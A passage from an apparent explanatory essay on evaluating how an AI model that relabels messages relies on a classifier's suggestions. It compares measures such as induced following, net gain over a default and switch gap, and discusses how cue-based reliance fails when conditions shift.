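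Fok and Weld argue that an adviser's explanations improve decisions only if they help the person check the recommendation. Highlighting the word "wonderful" in a message, for example, doesn't show whether the message is sincere. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) replies that an explanation can help without proving the recommendation right, because it may be correlated with whether the adviser is right. If the classifier is often wrong when it relies on words of praise, a receiver that knows this can use the highlighted word as a warning. To test whether a receiver does this, the experimenter can shuffle the explanations in the same way as the scores.

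### Which claims each measure supports

| Measure | Claim it supports | Claim that needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| Induced following | The suggestions changed this share of the labels | The receiver weighed them before adopting them |
| Net gain over a stated default | The final labels are better than the default on similar messages | The receiver chose well, or would do so with another adviser |
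| Switch gap or d′ | The receiver accepts right suggestions more readily than wrong ones | It recognises good suggestions and not just its own weak answers |
| Response to the adviser's stated accuracy | The receiver uses information about the adviser | Using it makes more labels correct |
| Acknowledgement rate | The reasoning refers to the suggestion | The reasoning gives the real cause of the answer |

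A single switch rate is even weaker evidence of judgement. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures, under other names, relative self-reliance (keeping right answers) and relative AI reliance (accepting right advice) when several other models agree on an answer. Its main result is that the methods for reducing conformity all lie on one trade-off curve between the two. A prompt that moves a receiver along such a curve changes its willingness to switch but doesn't improve its judgement.

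A company may need correct labels and not care how the receiver chooses them. If its classifier is fixed, its mix of messages is stable and reference labels arrive quickly, it should judge the receiver by the net gain over the right default. It should then use a receiver that relies on message length if that receiver reaches 81% accuracy and the classifier alone reaches 80%. Accuracy on real messages also includes the effects of problems that nobody thought to test. A receiver with excellent judgement about advice may still give worse final labels than one with poor judgement, as Blake does compared with Avery. Fok and Weld also consider overall performance a better objective than appropriate reliance.

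The reply is weaker if conditions change before new reference labels arrive. If long messages stop being harder, the accuracy of the receiver that relies on length falls to 76.3%, worse than using the classifier alone. That change would not affect the receiver that relies on its own confidence. But if a retrained classifier became no better than a coin flip, that receiver would keep switching as often, and its accuracy would fall to about 67%. If a retrained classifier reported high confidence on every message, the receiver that relies on those scores would copy it every time. The company could discover each of these failures by measuring accuracy again, but only after staff had labelled enough new messages. If the company knows which cue its receiver uses, it can tell which changes require a new test before it relies on the labels.
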